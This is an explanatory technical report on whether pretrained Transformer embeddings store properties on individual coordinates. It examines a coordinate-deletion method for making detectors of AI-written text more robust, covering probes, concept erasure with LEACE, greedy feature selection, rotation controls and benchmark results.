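# Removing embedding coordinates: do pretrained Transformers place properties on individual dimensions?

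## What would it mean for a property to lie on an embedding coordinate?

A Transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It can turn a text into an *embedding*, a fixed-length list of numbers that a program can use to sort, search or classify the text. In the standard versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used Transformers, the list has 768 entries. Engineers pretrain such models on large collections of text, usually by having them predict missing or upcoming words. This training doesn't assign a meaning to any particular entry, but some entries may acquire one anyway. If the topic of a text ended up on entries 12, 300 and 511, for example, setting those three to zero would remove the topic from the embedding and leave everything else intact.

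Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, proposed that pretrained Transformers behave somewhat like this. They were building a detector of AI-written text and wanted to remove the topic and style information that caused it to make errors. Their proposal combines a few claims that can be true or false independently, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

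### From a text to a vector

A Transformer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each one in a table. The table returns a vector of $d$ numbers, the token embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes another vector of length $d$ and adds it on. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the vector for one token after layer $i$ is

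$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = e,$$

where $e$ is the token embedding, $a^{(i)}$ the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ the MLP output. This running sum is the *residual stream*. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out, many researchers simply call these vectors embeddings, and for present purposes the two are the same object: an embedding is the residual stream at whatever point someone reads it off. (BERT and RoBERTa also recentre and rescale the sum after each addition.)

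A text of $T$ tokens gives $T$ vectors, $r_1, \dots, r_T$. *Mean pooling* averages them into one text embedding, $z = \frac{1}{T}(r_1 + \dots + r_T)$. Kuznetsov and colleagues pooled the last layer's vectors this way. Each entry of $z$ is the mean of the same entry across the token vectors, so setting an entry to zero in every token vector before pooling gives the same embedding as setting it to zero in $z$.

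The entries of $z$ are its *coordinates*. Let $e_1 = [1, 0, \dots, 0]$, $e_2 = [0, 1, \dots, 0]$, and so on up to $e_d$. Then $z = z_1 e_1 + \dots + z_d e_d$. These vectors form the *standard basis*, or the model's native axes. Other axes would describe the same points equally well, just as rotating the grid on a map doesn't move the towns.

To find out whether an embedding contains a property, researchers usually train a *linear probe*. The probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, $s = w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d + c$, and predicts, for example, "past tense" when $s$ is positive. Researchers fit the weights on labelled texts, then measure accuracy on new texts to see how much of the property a weighted sum can recover. High accuracy does not show that the model uses the property. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) warn that parts of a network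 often correlate with a concept without causally affecting how the network handles it.

A more important limitation here is that the accuracy of a probe on the whole embedding does not depend on the choice of axes. Suppose someone rotates every embedding $z$ by the same matrix $Q$. A probe with weights $Qw$ then gives the same scores as the original probe with weights $w$, because $(Qw)\cdot(Qz) = w \cdot z$. The usual penalty on large weights does not distinguish the two, since it depends only on the length of $w$, which rotation preserves. A probe that detects tense with 95% accuracy is therefore no evidence that tense lies on any coordinate. To learn about the coordinates, one has to interfere with them, for instance by deleting some and retraining the probe.

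### The hypothesis

Kuznetsov and colleagues start from the observation that Transformers tend to *disentangle* some properties of their data during training, that is, to put them in separate parts of the representation. They cite earlier work that had found interpretations for certain neurons and embedding dimensions. They call disentanglement of this kind "built-in", since it comes with the pretrained model, and conjecture that it may produce "meaningful subspaces spanned by a subset of the standard basis". The subspace spanned by $e_3$ and $e_7$ consists of all vectors with zeros everywhere except at positions 3 and 7. Projecting an embedding onto it means keeping those two coordinates and setting the other 766 to zero. In general, for a set $S$ of coordinates to keep,

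$$z' = \sum_{i \in S} z_i e_i.$$

The standard basis was attractive because it comes with the model. The obvious alternative, principal component analysis, computes the directions along which a given dataset varies most, so it needs a dataset that represents the texts the detector will later be used on. Someone building a detector often has only a small dataset. The standard axes might reflect what the model learned from its far larger pretraining corpus.

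This conjecture combines two claims, that training separates properties from one another and that the separation follows the coordinates. Evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. The same paper acknowledges in an appendix that the low-variance subspace its method looks for may exist even if no subset of the standard basis spans it.

### Two properties in two dimensions

An example with $d = 2$ shows the gap between the two steps. Let $a$ and $b$ be two properties of a text, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally common, and let the embedding be $(a, b)$. Deleting coordinate 1 gives $(0, b)$. A probe on this vector predicts $a$ with only 50% accuracy, which is chance, but still predicts $b$ with 100% accuracy.

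Now rotate the four points by 45 degrees. The embedding becomes

$$\left(\frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2},\ \frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

so the points sit at $(0, \sqrt2)$, $(\sqrt2, 0)$, $(-\sqrt2, 0)$ and $(0, -\sqrt2)$. No distance between points has changed, and a probe on both coordinates still recovers both properties perfectly. But deleting coordinate 1 leaves only $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. When $a$ and $b$ agree, which happens half the time, this number is $\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$ and reveals both. When they differ it is 0 and reveals nothing about which is which, so a probe is right half the time. Overall accuracy is $\frac12 \cdot 1 + \frac12 \cdot \frac12 = 75\%$ for $a$, and the same for $b$. The deletion that removed one property and spared the other now damages both and removes neither.

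Yet $a$ and $b$ are just as disentangled as before, because they still lie along perpendicular directions, though these no longer coincide with the axes. Here $a$ varies along the unit vector $u = (1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt2)$. Once $u$ is known, subtracting the embedding's component along it erases $a$ and leaves $b$ intact.

Two more embeddings, which are not rotations of the original, show that reading a coordinate and deleting it are different tests. The table gives the best accuracy for $a$ and $b$ using coordinate 1 alone, and then using what remains after deleting it. In every row, using both coordinates together gives 100% accuracy for both $a$ and $b$.

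| Embedding | Coordinate 1 alone: $a$ | Coordinate 1 alone: $b$ | Coordinate 1 deleted: $a$ | Coordinate 1 deleted: $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,\ b)$ | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| $(a,\ b)$ rotated by 45° | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| $(a,\ a+b)$ | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| $(a+b,\ b)$ | 75% | 75% | 50% | 100% |

With $(a, a+b)$, coordinate 1 encodes only $a$, but deleting it doesn't fully remove $a$ because coordinate 2 also carries some information about it. With $(a+b, b)$, coordinate 1 mixes the two properties, yet deleting it removes $a$ and leaves $b$ intact. So how closely a coordinate matches a property doesn't determine whether deleting the coordinate removes that property. Unlike $a$ and $b$ in this example, real properties are rarely independent. If $a$ and $b$ agreed in 80% of texts, $b$ alone would predict $a$ with 80% accuracy, so no deletion that spared $b$ could reduce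 that accuracy to chance.

### Four arrangements

In a full-sized embedding, properties could be stored in at least four ways, and one model may well use different ways for different properties.

The simplest arrangement is *one property per coordinate*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation basis-aligned when every feature's direction is a standard basis vector. A $d$-dimensional embedding arranged this way can represent at most $d$ features, and interpreting it would only require labelling each coordinate.

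A looser arrangement confines a property to *a small set of coordinates*, in any combination. Sentence length might occupy coordinates 3, 40 and 41, even if none of them is a useful measure of length by itself. Deleting one of the three would partially damage the property, as in the rotated example, while deleting all three would remove it. The phrase about subsets of the standard basis most naturally describes this arrangement, and the hypothesis requires nothing stronger. The set must be reasonably small, or at least leave enough coordinates for other properties, because every property trivially lies within the set of all 768 coordinates.

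Properties may also occupy *separate subspaces that are not aligned with the coordinates*, as in the rotated example. The more coordinates a direction is spread across, the smaller the share on each one. A direction spread evenly across 768 coordinates has only 1/768 of its squared length, about 0.13%, on each. Deleting a few coordinates would then barely affect the property, and would do about as much harm to every other property stored the same way. Subtracting the right direction would still remove the property.

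The last arrangement is *superposition*, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions. Only $d$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with $d$, and a model can use these extra directions if few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 in a small network that compressed five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. When all the features were usually active, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

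Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, a measurement along its neighbour's direction gives $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ even if the neighbouring feature is inactive. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies a version of the same toy model with equally important features, states that the directions can be perpendicular as long as the number of represented features does not exceed the number of dimensions, and that beyond this they have to overlap. When directions overlap, deleting one feature also alters others. In the pentagon, removing exactly the right direction for one feature leaves the other four on a single line.

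Researchers disagree about how far trained language models rely on superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the classic evidence for it, from an early image-recognition network, resulted mostly from that network's architecture. But this argument is about neurons, which the hypothesis does not concern.

### Coordinates and neurons

In this report, "neuron" means only a hidden unit inside an MLP block, though the literature uses the word loosely; Mueller and colleagues, for example, apply it to any entry of any activation vector. In simplified form, an MLP block takes the residual vector $r$, computes $h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, r)$, and adds $m = W_{\text{out}}\, h$ back to the stream. The entries of $h$ are the neurons. Elhage and colleagues give four neurons per residual coordinate as the typical ratio, which for $d = 768$ makes 3,072 in each layer. The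 function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, which ties the neurons to their axes. For example, the function that sets negative numbers to zero turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. Rotating that result by the 45 degrees used above gives $(1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt2)$, whereas rotating $(1, -1)$ first gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which the function leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, rotating the axes of $h$ generally changes what the network computes.

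The residual stream has no such function acting on its entries. If we replace $r$ by $Qr$, $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$, and make the matching changes in the attention blocks, the network behaves identically (leaving aside some details of the normalisation steps). Elhage and colleagues therefore concluded in 2021 that it does not really make sense to inspect single coordinates of the residual stream. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reported that, contrary to this theory, the coordinates of real models do differ from random directions, for reasons that seem to lie in how the models are trained.

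The hypothesis of Kuznetsov and colleagues is about these residual coordinates, where the architecture gives it little support. Results on neurons do not carry over, because they could all be correct even if the 768 coordinates of a text embedding were arbitrary. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that keeps the language model Llama 3.1 8B choosing correctly between singular and plural verbs when all other units are held at their average values. The set was about 100 times smaller when measured in neurons ($h$) than in the coordinates of the MLP output ($m$), which is one matrix multiplication further on. Several recent papers present evidence that neurons are interpretable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find them sparse and easy to describe concisely, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,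 Part 1*, find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

### What depends on the answer

If the coordinates are arbitrary, studying them one at a time reveals nothing more than studying random directions would, as de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) put it in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. An analyst who finds that coordinate 300 correlates with sentence length would have found a similar correlation along many random directions, and deleting coordinate 300 would amount to deleting a random direction. If the coordinates do carry properties, comparisons based only on distances between embeddings miss part of what the model has learned, because no rotation changes those distances.

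A property that sat on a few coordinates would be easy to locate and trivial to remove. The coordinates form a finite list that anyone can check one at a time, whereas there are infinitely many directions, and finding a useful one generally means training something extra, such as a probe, on labelled examples.

A coordinate can be worth examining even if it responds to several unrelated things. De Varda and colleagues note that such a coordinate may still favour some of them more than a random mixture of all coordinates would. A correlation or a drop in accuracy therefore doesn't establish whether a property lies on a coordinate without a comparison to random directions.

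## How are coordinates chosen and removed?

Deleting coordinates amounts to multiplying the embedding by a very simple matrix. Let $M$ be a $d \times d$ matrix with zeros everywhere off its diagonal and, on the diagonal, a 1 for each coordinate to keep and a 0 for each coordinate to delete. Then

$$z' = Mz, \qquad M = \mathrm{diag}(m_1, \dots, m_d), \quad m_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

$M$ is a projection because multiplying by it a second time changes nothing, and $Mz$ is the nearest point to $z$ in the subspace spanned by the kept axes. For $d = 768$ there are $2^{768}$ such matrices, roughly $10^{231}$. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing one, since applying it is trivial.

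### Zeroing, dropping and averaging

Suppose an engineer sets coordinate $i$ to zero in every embedding and then trains a new classifier. The weight $w_i$ can't affect any prediction because it always multiplies zero, so the usual penalty on large weights drives it to exactly zero. The resulting classifier is the same as if column $i$ had been dropped from the table of embeddings. Replacing the coordinate with its average $\mu_i$ also gives the same classifier, provided the intercept isn't penalized, because $w_i\mu_i$ is a constant that the intercept can add without penalty.

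Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove more generally, in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, that if two projections destroy the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without a weight penalty makes the same predictions after either one. The retrained classifier therefore makes the same predictions whether position $i$ is set to zero or filled with the best linear estimate from the other 767 coordinates. With a weight penalty, the predictions can differ.

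Zeroing and averaging destroy the same information, but they affect the scores of a fixed classifier differently. Zeroing coordinate $i$ changes the score by $-w_i z_i$, while averaging changes it by $-w_i(z_i - \mu_i)$. The two changes differ by $w_i\mu_i$, which is the same for every text. If a coordinate has mean 10, varies by about 0.1 and has weight 0.5, zeroing it lowers every score by about 5, which may push most texts across the decision boundary. Averaging it shifts a typical score by only 0.05.

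The problem also arises inside language models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) points out that a direction with a large, nearly constant value can act as a hidden intercept, so zeroing it raises the loss even though it carries no information about the input. The paper substitutes the mean instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls zero an arbitrary value and lists other substitutes, such as the component's value on a different input or the constant that minimises the model's loss. If a fixed classifier fails after a coordinate is zeroed, its failure is therefore poor evidence that the coordinate held a property. Kuznetsov and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining their detector after each deletion.

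### The greedy search

Kuznetsov and colleagues looked for coordinates that worsened their detector's transfer from one *domain*, or kind of text, to another. They used Wikipedia articles and Reddit answers because transfer between these two domains was the worst in their data.

1. Leave out coordinate 1, train a logistic regression on the Wikipedia texts, and measure its accuracy on the Reddit texts. Put coordinate 1 back and do the same for each of the others.
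2. Delete for good the coordinate whose absence raised the accuracy on Reddit most. If every deletion lowers the accuracy, take the one that lowers it least.
3. Repeat with the remaining 767 coordinates, then with 766, until only one is left.
4. Look back over the run, find the point where accuracy on Reddit peaked, and list the coordinates that had gone by then.
5. Swap the domains and run everything again to get a second list.
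6. Remove the coordinates that appear on both lists.

Only coordinates on both lists are removed, so a coordinate stays if it was worth keeping in either direction. For example, if the first list were {3, 40, 41, 90} and the second {3, 41, 200}, coordinates 3 and 41 would be removed. Some overlap between the lists is expected by chance, since two random lists that each contained half of the 768 coordinates would share 192 on average.

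The first round requires 768 classifiers, the second 767, and the last round 2, since with two coordinates left there are two to try. One direction therefore costs

$$768 + 767 + \dots + 2 = \frac{768 \cdot 769}{2} - 1 = 295{,}295$$

fits, and both directions together cost 590,590. At a tenth of a second per fit this takes about 16 hours. That is a lot of computing for a linear classifier, though nothing next to $2^{768}$.

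The drawback of this saving is that the algorithm can miss better combinations, because it tests one deletion at a time and never restores a coordinate. Suppose coordinates 5 and 9 hold identical copies of topic information that misleads the detector. Deleting either one barely changes the accuracy, since the classifier can still use the other. Deleting both would help, but testing them one at a time doesn't show this.

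The search also does not target any particular property. It ranks coordinates by transfer accuracy, and the ones it removes may carry topic, sentence length, punctuation habits or some mixture. Kuznetsov and colleagues repeated the search after stripping out every character except English letters, digits and four punctuation marks, and concluded that this preprocessing can significantly influence which coordinates it selects. Finding out which properties were removed requires training probes on the remaining coordinates.

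The search can also overfit its two domains. It uses accuracy on Reddit to choose which coordinates to remove, so that accuracy is no longer a fair measure of how well the removal worked. If no deletion had any real effect and the measured changes in accuracy were independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the highest-scoring of 768 deletions would still appear to raise accuracy by about 1 point, and the next round would build on that deletion.

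*A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size* (Reunanen, 2004) showed how large this effect can be. On a dataset with 40 features, a greedy search that added features one by one found a best subset of 12. By the scores that guided the search, this subset raised accuracy from about 74% to over 79%, but on fresh data it did 2.4 points worse than the full set. Reunanen attributes the gap to the number of candidates. There is only one full set, but there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 features out of 40, and some of them will do well by luck. Although a greedy search visits only a small fraction of the possible subsets, that was enough to produce a spurious peak at 12 features. The peak that fixes the stopping point in step 4 could arise in the same way.

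Reunanen (2003) had already found, in *Overfitting in Making Comparisons Between Variable Selection Methods*, that the bias also distorts comparisons between selection methods. The solution in both papers is to test on data that wasn't used in the search. For the coordinates that Kuznetsov and colleagues removed, improved transfer between Wikipedia and Reddit therefore deserves little weight, and results on other domains deserve much more. Using the intersection of the two lists doesn't replace such a test, since both lists come from the same pair of domains.

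### Choosing by variance

A much cheaper method needs no labels at all. Kuznetsov and colleagues reason that topic and style account for most of the variation among texts, so a detector should work with whatever varies little. They call this remainder a *residual subspace*. For a set $S$ of coordinates, the share of the total variance that it retains is

$$\mathrm{RV}(S) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{Var}(z_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}(z_i)}.$$

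To keep at most 10% of the variance, one sorts the coordinates by variance and keeps the lowest-variance ones, stopping before their combined share exceeds 10%. This takes one pass through the data and requires no classifiers.

It can fail even where a suitable subspace exists. For example, if two coordinates each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, the points form a narrow diagonal cloud. Either coordinate alone retains 50% of the variance, but the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, which runs across the cloud, has variance $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and retains only 5%.

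Principal component analysis (PCA) can find such directions, because its components are perpendicular directions ordered from greatest variance to least. Kuznetsov and colleagues prove that the last $d - k$ components span the subspace with the least variance of any subspace of that dimension. The first $k$ components span the $k$-dimensional subspace with the most variance. Since the total variance is the same along any complete set of perpendicular axes, the remaining $d - k$ components must have the least.

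This optimality concerns variance in one dataset, and a component with low variance can still be relevant to a topic. When Kuznetsov and colleagues removed the quarter of components with the highest variance, detectors built on all three models they tested got worse. Removing low-variance components did little harm but brought no significant improvement.

They take the contrast with their coordinate search, which did improve transfer, as support for their hypothesis about the standard basis. But the comparison changes both the axes, from native coordinates to principal components, and the selection method, from a greedy search guided by labels and hundreds of thousands of fits to a ranking by variance. Running the greedy search over the principal components would have isolated the effect of the axes.

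### Erasing a chosen property

When the aim is to remove one particular property, labels for that property allow a direct solution. *Concept erasure* changes embeddings so that a linear probe can no longer recover the property. The best-known method is LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*. Let $y$ be the label, written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Let $\Sigma_{zz}$ be the covariance matrix of the embeddings and $\Sigma_{zy}$ the *cross-covariance matrix*, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, y_j)$. Then

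$$r(z) = z - W^{+} P\, W \,(z - \mathbb{E}[z]), \qquad W = (\Sigma_{zz}^{1/2})^{+},$$

where $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{zy}$ and the sign $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that exists for every matrix.

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean, then *whitens* the result, which means rescaling it so that the variance is the same in every direction. It picks out the part of the whitened vector that correlates with the label, undoes the whitening, and subtracts that part from the original embedding. For any convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises, no linear predictor can then reach a lower expected loss than the best one that gives the same answer for every text. Of all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that achieve this, LEACE moves the embeddings least in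 mean squared distance.

Belrose and colleagues' method removed only 17 dimensions from BERT embeddings when it erased part of speech, a label with 18 classes. An older method, INLP, trains a probe, projects out the directions the probe used, and repeats. After 20 repetitions it had removed 360 dimensions, and a new probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common class.

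Kuznetsov and colleagues also used LEACE without its mean term. Omitting that term shifts every embedding by the same vector, and a retrained classifier corrects for the shift by adjusting its intercept.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the guarantee applies to the data used to compute the formula but does not automatically extend to new data, and that a nonlinear probe may still recover the property. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) finds that existing erasure methods are generally vulnerable to nonlinear probes, and measures how much useful information a stronger, nonlinear erasure loses as it proceeds.

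A linear rule can still predict a property after LEACE if it is judged by accuracy instead of a convex loss. Suppose a coordinate equals 0 in every present-tense text, while in past-tense texts it equals 1 in 90% and $-9$ in the other 10%. Both averages are 0, so a logistic regression trained on equal numbers of each assigns every text the same probability. Yet the rule "past tense if the value exceeds 0.5" is right 95% of the time. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) therefore treats zero covariance in a sample as a weaker condition than the failure of every linear classifier, and both as weaker than full statistical independence.

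### When does deletion erase a property?

The theorem behind LEACE also answers this question. Belrose and colleagues prove that a map $r(z) = Pz + b$, for any matrix $P$ and constant $b$, protects a label from linear predictors in the sense above if and only if $P\,\Sigma_{zy} = 0$. For coordinate removal, $P$ is the diagonal matrix $M$. Multiplying by $M$ blanks the rows of $\Sigma_{zy}$ that belong to deleted coordinates and leaves the other rows as they were. So deletion erases the property exactly when

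$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, y_j) = 0 \quad \text{for every kept coordinate } i \text{ and every class } j.$$

For a yes/no property that holds in a share $p$ of texts, this covariance has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, y) = p(1-p)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[z_i \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[z_i \mid y = 0]\bigr).$$

Every kept coordinate must have the same average in texts with the property as in texts without it. Every weighted sum of kept coordinates then has equal averages too, so using one to predict the property can't give a lower convex loss than a constant guess. If any kept coordinate has unequal averages, giving it a small weight lowers the loss.

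The hypothesis about native axes now means that, for some properties, only a few rows of $\Sigma_{zy}$ are non-negligible. Rotating the embeddings by $Q$ turns this matrix into $Q\Sigma_{zy}$. For a yes/no property, $\Sigma_{zy}$ is a single column, and rotation preserves its length but redistributes its entries. A random rotation spreads one large entry over all 768 rows. LEACE removes one direction with or without the rotation, whereas coordinate removal must remove a dimension for every non-zero row.

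A small example shows how a faint copy of a property can survive. Let $a$, $b$ and $n$ be independent, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the embedding be

$$z = (3a,\ b,\ n,\ 0.2a + n).$$

The covariances with $a$ are $(3, 0, 0, 0.2)$, so coordinate 1 accounts for 99.6% of the column's squared length and appears to be where $a$ is stored. The table gives the best accuracy of a linear classifier after each intervention.

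| Intervention | Remaining embedding | Covariances with $a$ | Accuracy for $a$ | Accuracy for $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(3a,\ b,\ n,\ 0.2a+n)$ | $(3, 0, 0, 0.2)$ | 100% | 100% |
| Delete coordinate 1 | $(0,\ b,\ n,\ 0.2a+n)$ | $(0, 0, 0, 0.2)$ | 100% | 100% |
| Delete coordinates 1 and 4 | $(0,\ b,\ n,\ 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0, 0)$ | 50% | 100% |
| LEACE | $(0,\ b,\ n,\ n)$ | $(0, 0, 0, 0)$ | 50% | 100% |

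With coordinate 1 removed, a probe can still recover $a$ exactly by subtracting coordinate 3 from coordinate 4, which leaves $0.2a$. Coordinate 3 has no covariance with $a$, but subtracting it cancels the $n$ that obscures $a$ in coordinate 4. A probe with a strong penalty on its weights might fail to recover $a$, because it needs large weights to amplify the small difference. A drop in a regularised probe's accuracy can therefore overstate how much of a property has been removed.

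Coordinates that each have a negligible correlation with the label can also explain much of its variance together. Suppose 700 kept coordinates are uncorrelated with one another and each has a correlation of 0.03 with the label. Each explains 0.09% of the label's variance, but together they explain $700 \times 0.0009 = 63\%$. Checking coordinates one at a time would make the property seem gone when most of it was still there, so the test has to be a probe trained on all the kept coordinates together.

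Deleting coordinates is also harder when the unwanted property is associated with the one worth keeping. Suppose the AI-written texts in a collection are more often about sport than the human-written ones. Ideally, the remaining coordinates would help distinguish AI-written from human-written texts but reveal nothing about topic, either across the whole collection or within each group. He et al. prove that this is impossible for linear predictors.

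If a coordinate carries no information about topic among texts of the same authorship, its average depends only on authorship, say $m_1$ for AI-written texts and $m_0$ for human-written ones. Its average over texts on topic $t$ is then $\pi_t m_1 + (1 - \pi_t)m_0$, where $\pi_t$ is the AI-written share of that topic. These shares differ between topics, so the averages can match only if $m_1 = m_0$, in which case the coordinate carries no information about authorship. Kuznetsov and colleagues had equal numbers of human and AI-written texts in each domain, which prevents this conflict for domain, but not for sentence length or any other trait that differs between human and AI-written text.

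### Repeating the search on rotated axes

Like the linear probes described earlier, a detector trained on the full embedding can't show whether the axes matter. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proves this for logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which penalizes the sum of squared weights. The training objective has a single best solution, and rotating the data rotates that solution with it, so every prediction stays the same.

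The result holds only if the coordinates are not rescaled separately beforehand, for instance to give each the same variance. It also fails for an L1 penalty, which depends on the sum of absolute weights, because rotating the weight vector $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees raises that sum from 1 to 1.41. Kuznetsov and colleagues used L2-regularised logistic regression with default settings, so their baseline accuracy would have been the same after any rotation of the axes.

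Deleting coordinates breaks the symmetry, and Ng lists most feature-selection algorithms among the methods whose results depend on the axes. An improvement after deletion might therefore reflect something about the native axes. But it might equally come from discarding dimensions when training data are scarce, or from overfitting to the search domains, and both could happen with any choice of axes.

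Ng also shows that when a single feature determines the label, any rotation-invariant method needs, in the worst case, a number of training examples that grows in proportion to the number of features, while good feature selection needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. In simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, the error of L2-regularised regression approached 50% as the number of irrelevant features grew. The L1 version, which tends to set weights to zero, stayed accurate even with 1,000 features. If the signal that transfers between domains were on a few native coordinates, selecting coordinates would give a similar advantage. A random rotation would spread the signal over all 768 coordinates and remove most of that advantage.

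A fair test of the axes, then, is to draw a random rotation $Q$, replace every embedding $z$ by $Qz$, and run the whole search again, including both directions and the intersection. In the original axes, the result is

$$z' = Q^{\top} M Q\, z.$$

One then compares the native and rotated versions on domains that neither search used. If the native axes were no different from random ones, they would rank first against 19 random rotations only 5% of the time. This test would take about 11.8 million fits in total, which is feasible on a cluster, and a search that deleted coordinates in batches would need far fewer. Kuznetsov and colleagues did not run this control. De Varda and colleagues apply the same principle with less computation. They find the axis that correlates best with a target on one part of the data, score it on another part, and repeat both steps after a rotation drawn uniformly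 at random.

Deleting random coordinates or directions is an easier comparison, but it tests something different. Belrose and colleagues made this comparison when they erased part of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, but it stayed at 0.69 when they removed random subspaces of the same size. This is good evidence that the model depends on those particular directions. If the greedy search beat random deletion, that would prove little, because a search guided by accuracy should beat random choice on any axes.

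Even if the native axes clearly outperformed rotated ones, the reason would remain uncertain. A few coordinates might have far larger variance than the rest, so deleting them would change the embedding more than deleting any randomly rotated axis could. Rescaling every coordinate to unit variance before comparing native with rotated axes would remove that advantage and leave only differences in the information the coordinates carry.

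## Did removing coordinates make detectors of AI-written text more robust?

Removing coordinates from BERT's embeddings raised a detector's accuracy on unfamiliar text by 6 to 14 percentage points. The gain was always less than 3 points for RoBERTa, and there was no overall gain for Phi-2, a larger language model. Kuznetsov and colleagues, who ran these tests in 2024, concluded that models like BERT and RoBERTa contain "disentangled elementary features learned in pretraining", some of them on separate coordinates. BERT's gain is large enough to need an explanation, but several explanations other than disentangled features fit it about as well.

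A classifier may separate human from AI-written text almost perfectly on the kind of text it was trained on but do little better than guessing on a new subject or generator, because it has learned quirks of its training corpus. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports this pattern for detectors built on hand-designed linguistic features. Tree-based classifiers scored highest on familiar data but overfitted to it, while linear ones generalised more consistently. If particular embedding coordinates encoded these quirks, deleting those coordinates would force the classifier to rely on more general features.

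### The experiment

Kuznetsov and colleagues left the language models themselves untouched and trained only a logistic regression on the mean-pooled embeddings. They used two datasets.

The SemEval dataset, from a 2024 competition, has 3,000 samples for each combination of five domains (Wikipedia, Reddit, WikiHow, arXiv and peer reviews from PeerRead) and five generators (GPT-3.5, davinci-003, Cohere, Dolly-v2 and BLOOMz). In the cross-domain test, a detector trained on one domain, with all generators pooled, was tested on the other four domains. In the cross-generator test, a detector trained on one generator's text, with all domains pooled, was tested on text from the other four generators.

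GPT-3D is smaller, with three domains (Wikipedia, Reddit and StackExchange) and two generators (davinci-003 and GPT-4o), which make six subsets. Each detector trains on a single subset. The results include cross-domain and cross-generator scores, plus a "cross-all" score that combines both shifts. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracy on human texts and the accuracy on AI texts, so guessing gives 50%.

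On SemEval, the RoBERTa detectors were nearly perfect on the domain they were trained on, but their performance varied widely on others. A detector trained on Reddit reached 91% on PeerRead, while one trained on arXiv reached only 54% on WikiHow. The hardest domains and generators tended to have unusual surface statistics. For example, BLOOMz, the hardest generator to transfer to or from, wrote very short sentences with many exclamation and question marks.

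The greedy search ran on the Wikipedia and Reddit parts of GPT-3D, and the coordinates it selected for a model stayed deleted in all later tests of that model. Two other kinds of deletion provide a comparison. One replaces the output of attention heads with zeros, either for all 12 heads in a layer or for a selected set of heads. The other uses LEACE to erase a single linguistic property, such as the depth of a sentence's syntactic tree or its "top constituents", the arrangement of its highest-level phrases.

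The table gives GPT-3D accuracies in percent, in the order cross-domain / cross-generator / cross-all.

| Intervention | RoBERTa | BERT | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 / 71.0 / 70.1 | 82.4 / 81.9 / 71.1 | 92.2 / 92.3 / 86.7 |
| Delete selected coordinates | 85.4 / 71.9 / 72.8 | 92.1 / 88.0 / 85.2 | 93.1 / 89.9 / 86.7 |
| Delete selected heads | 86.6 / 79.3 / 79.2 | 85.4 / 81.0 / 73.1 | not reported |
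| Delete all heads in layer 1 | 84.8 / 72.7 / 72.9 | 83.2 / 77.8 / 69.3 | 85.5 / 89.5 / 78.0 |
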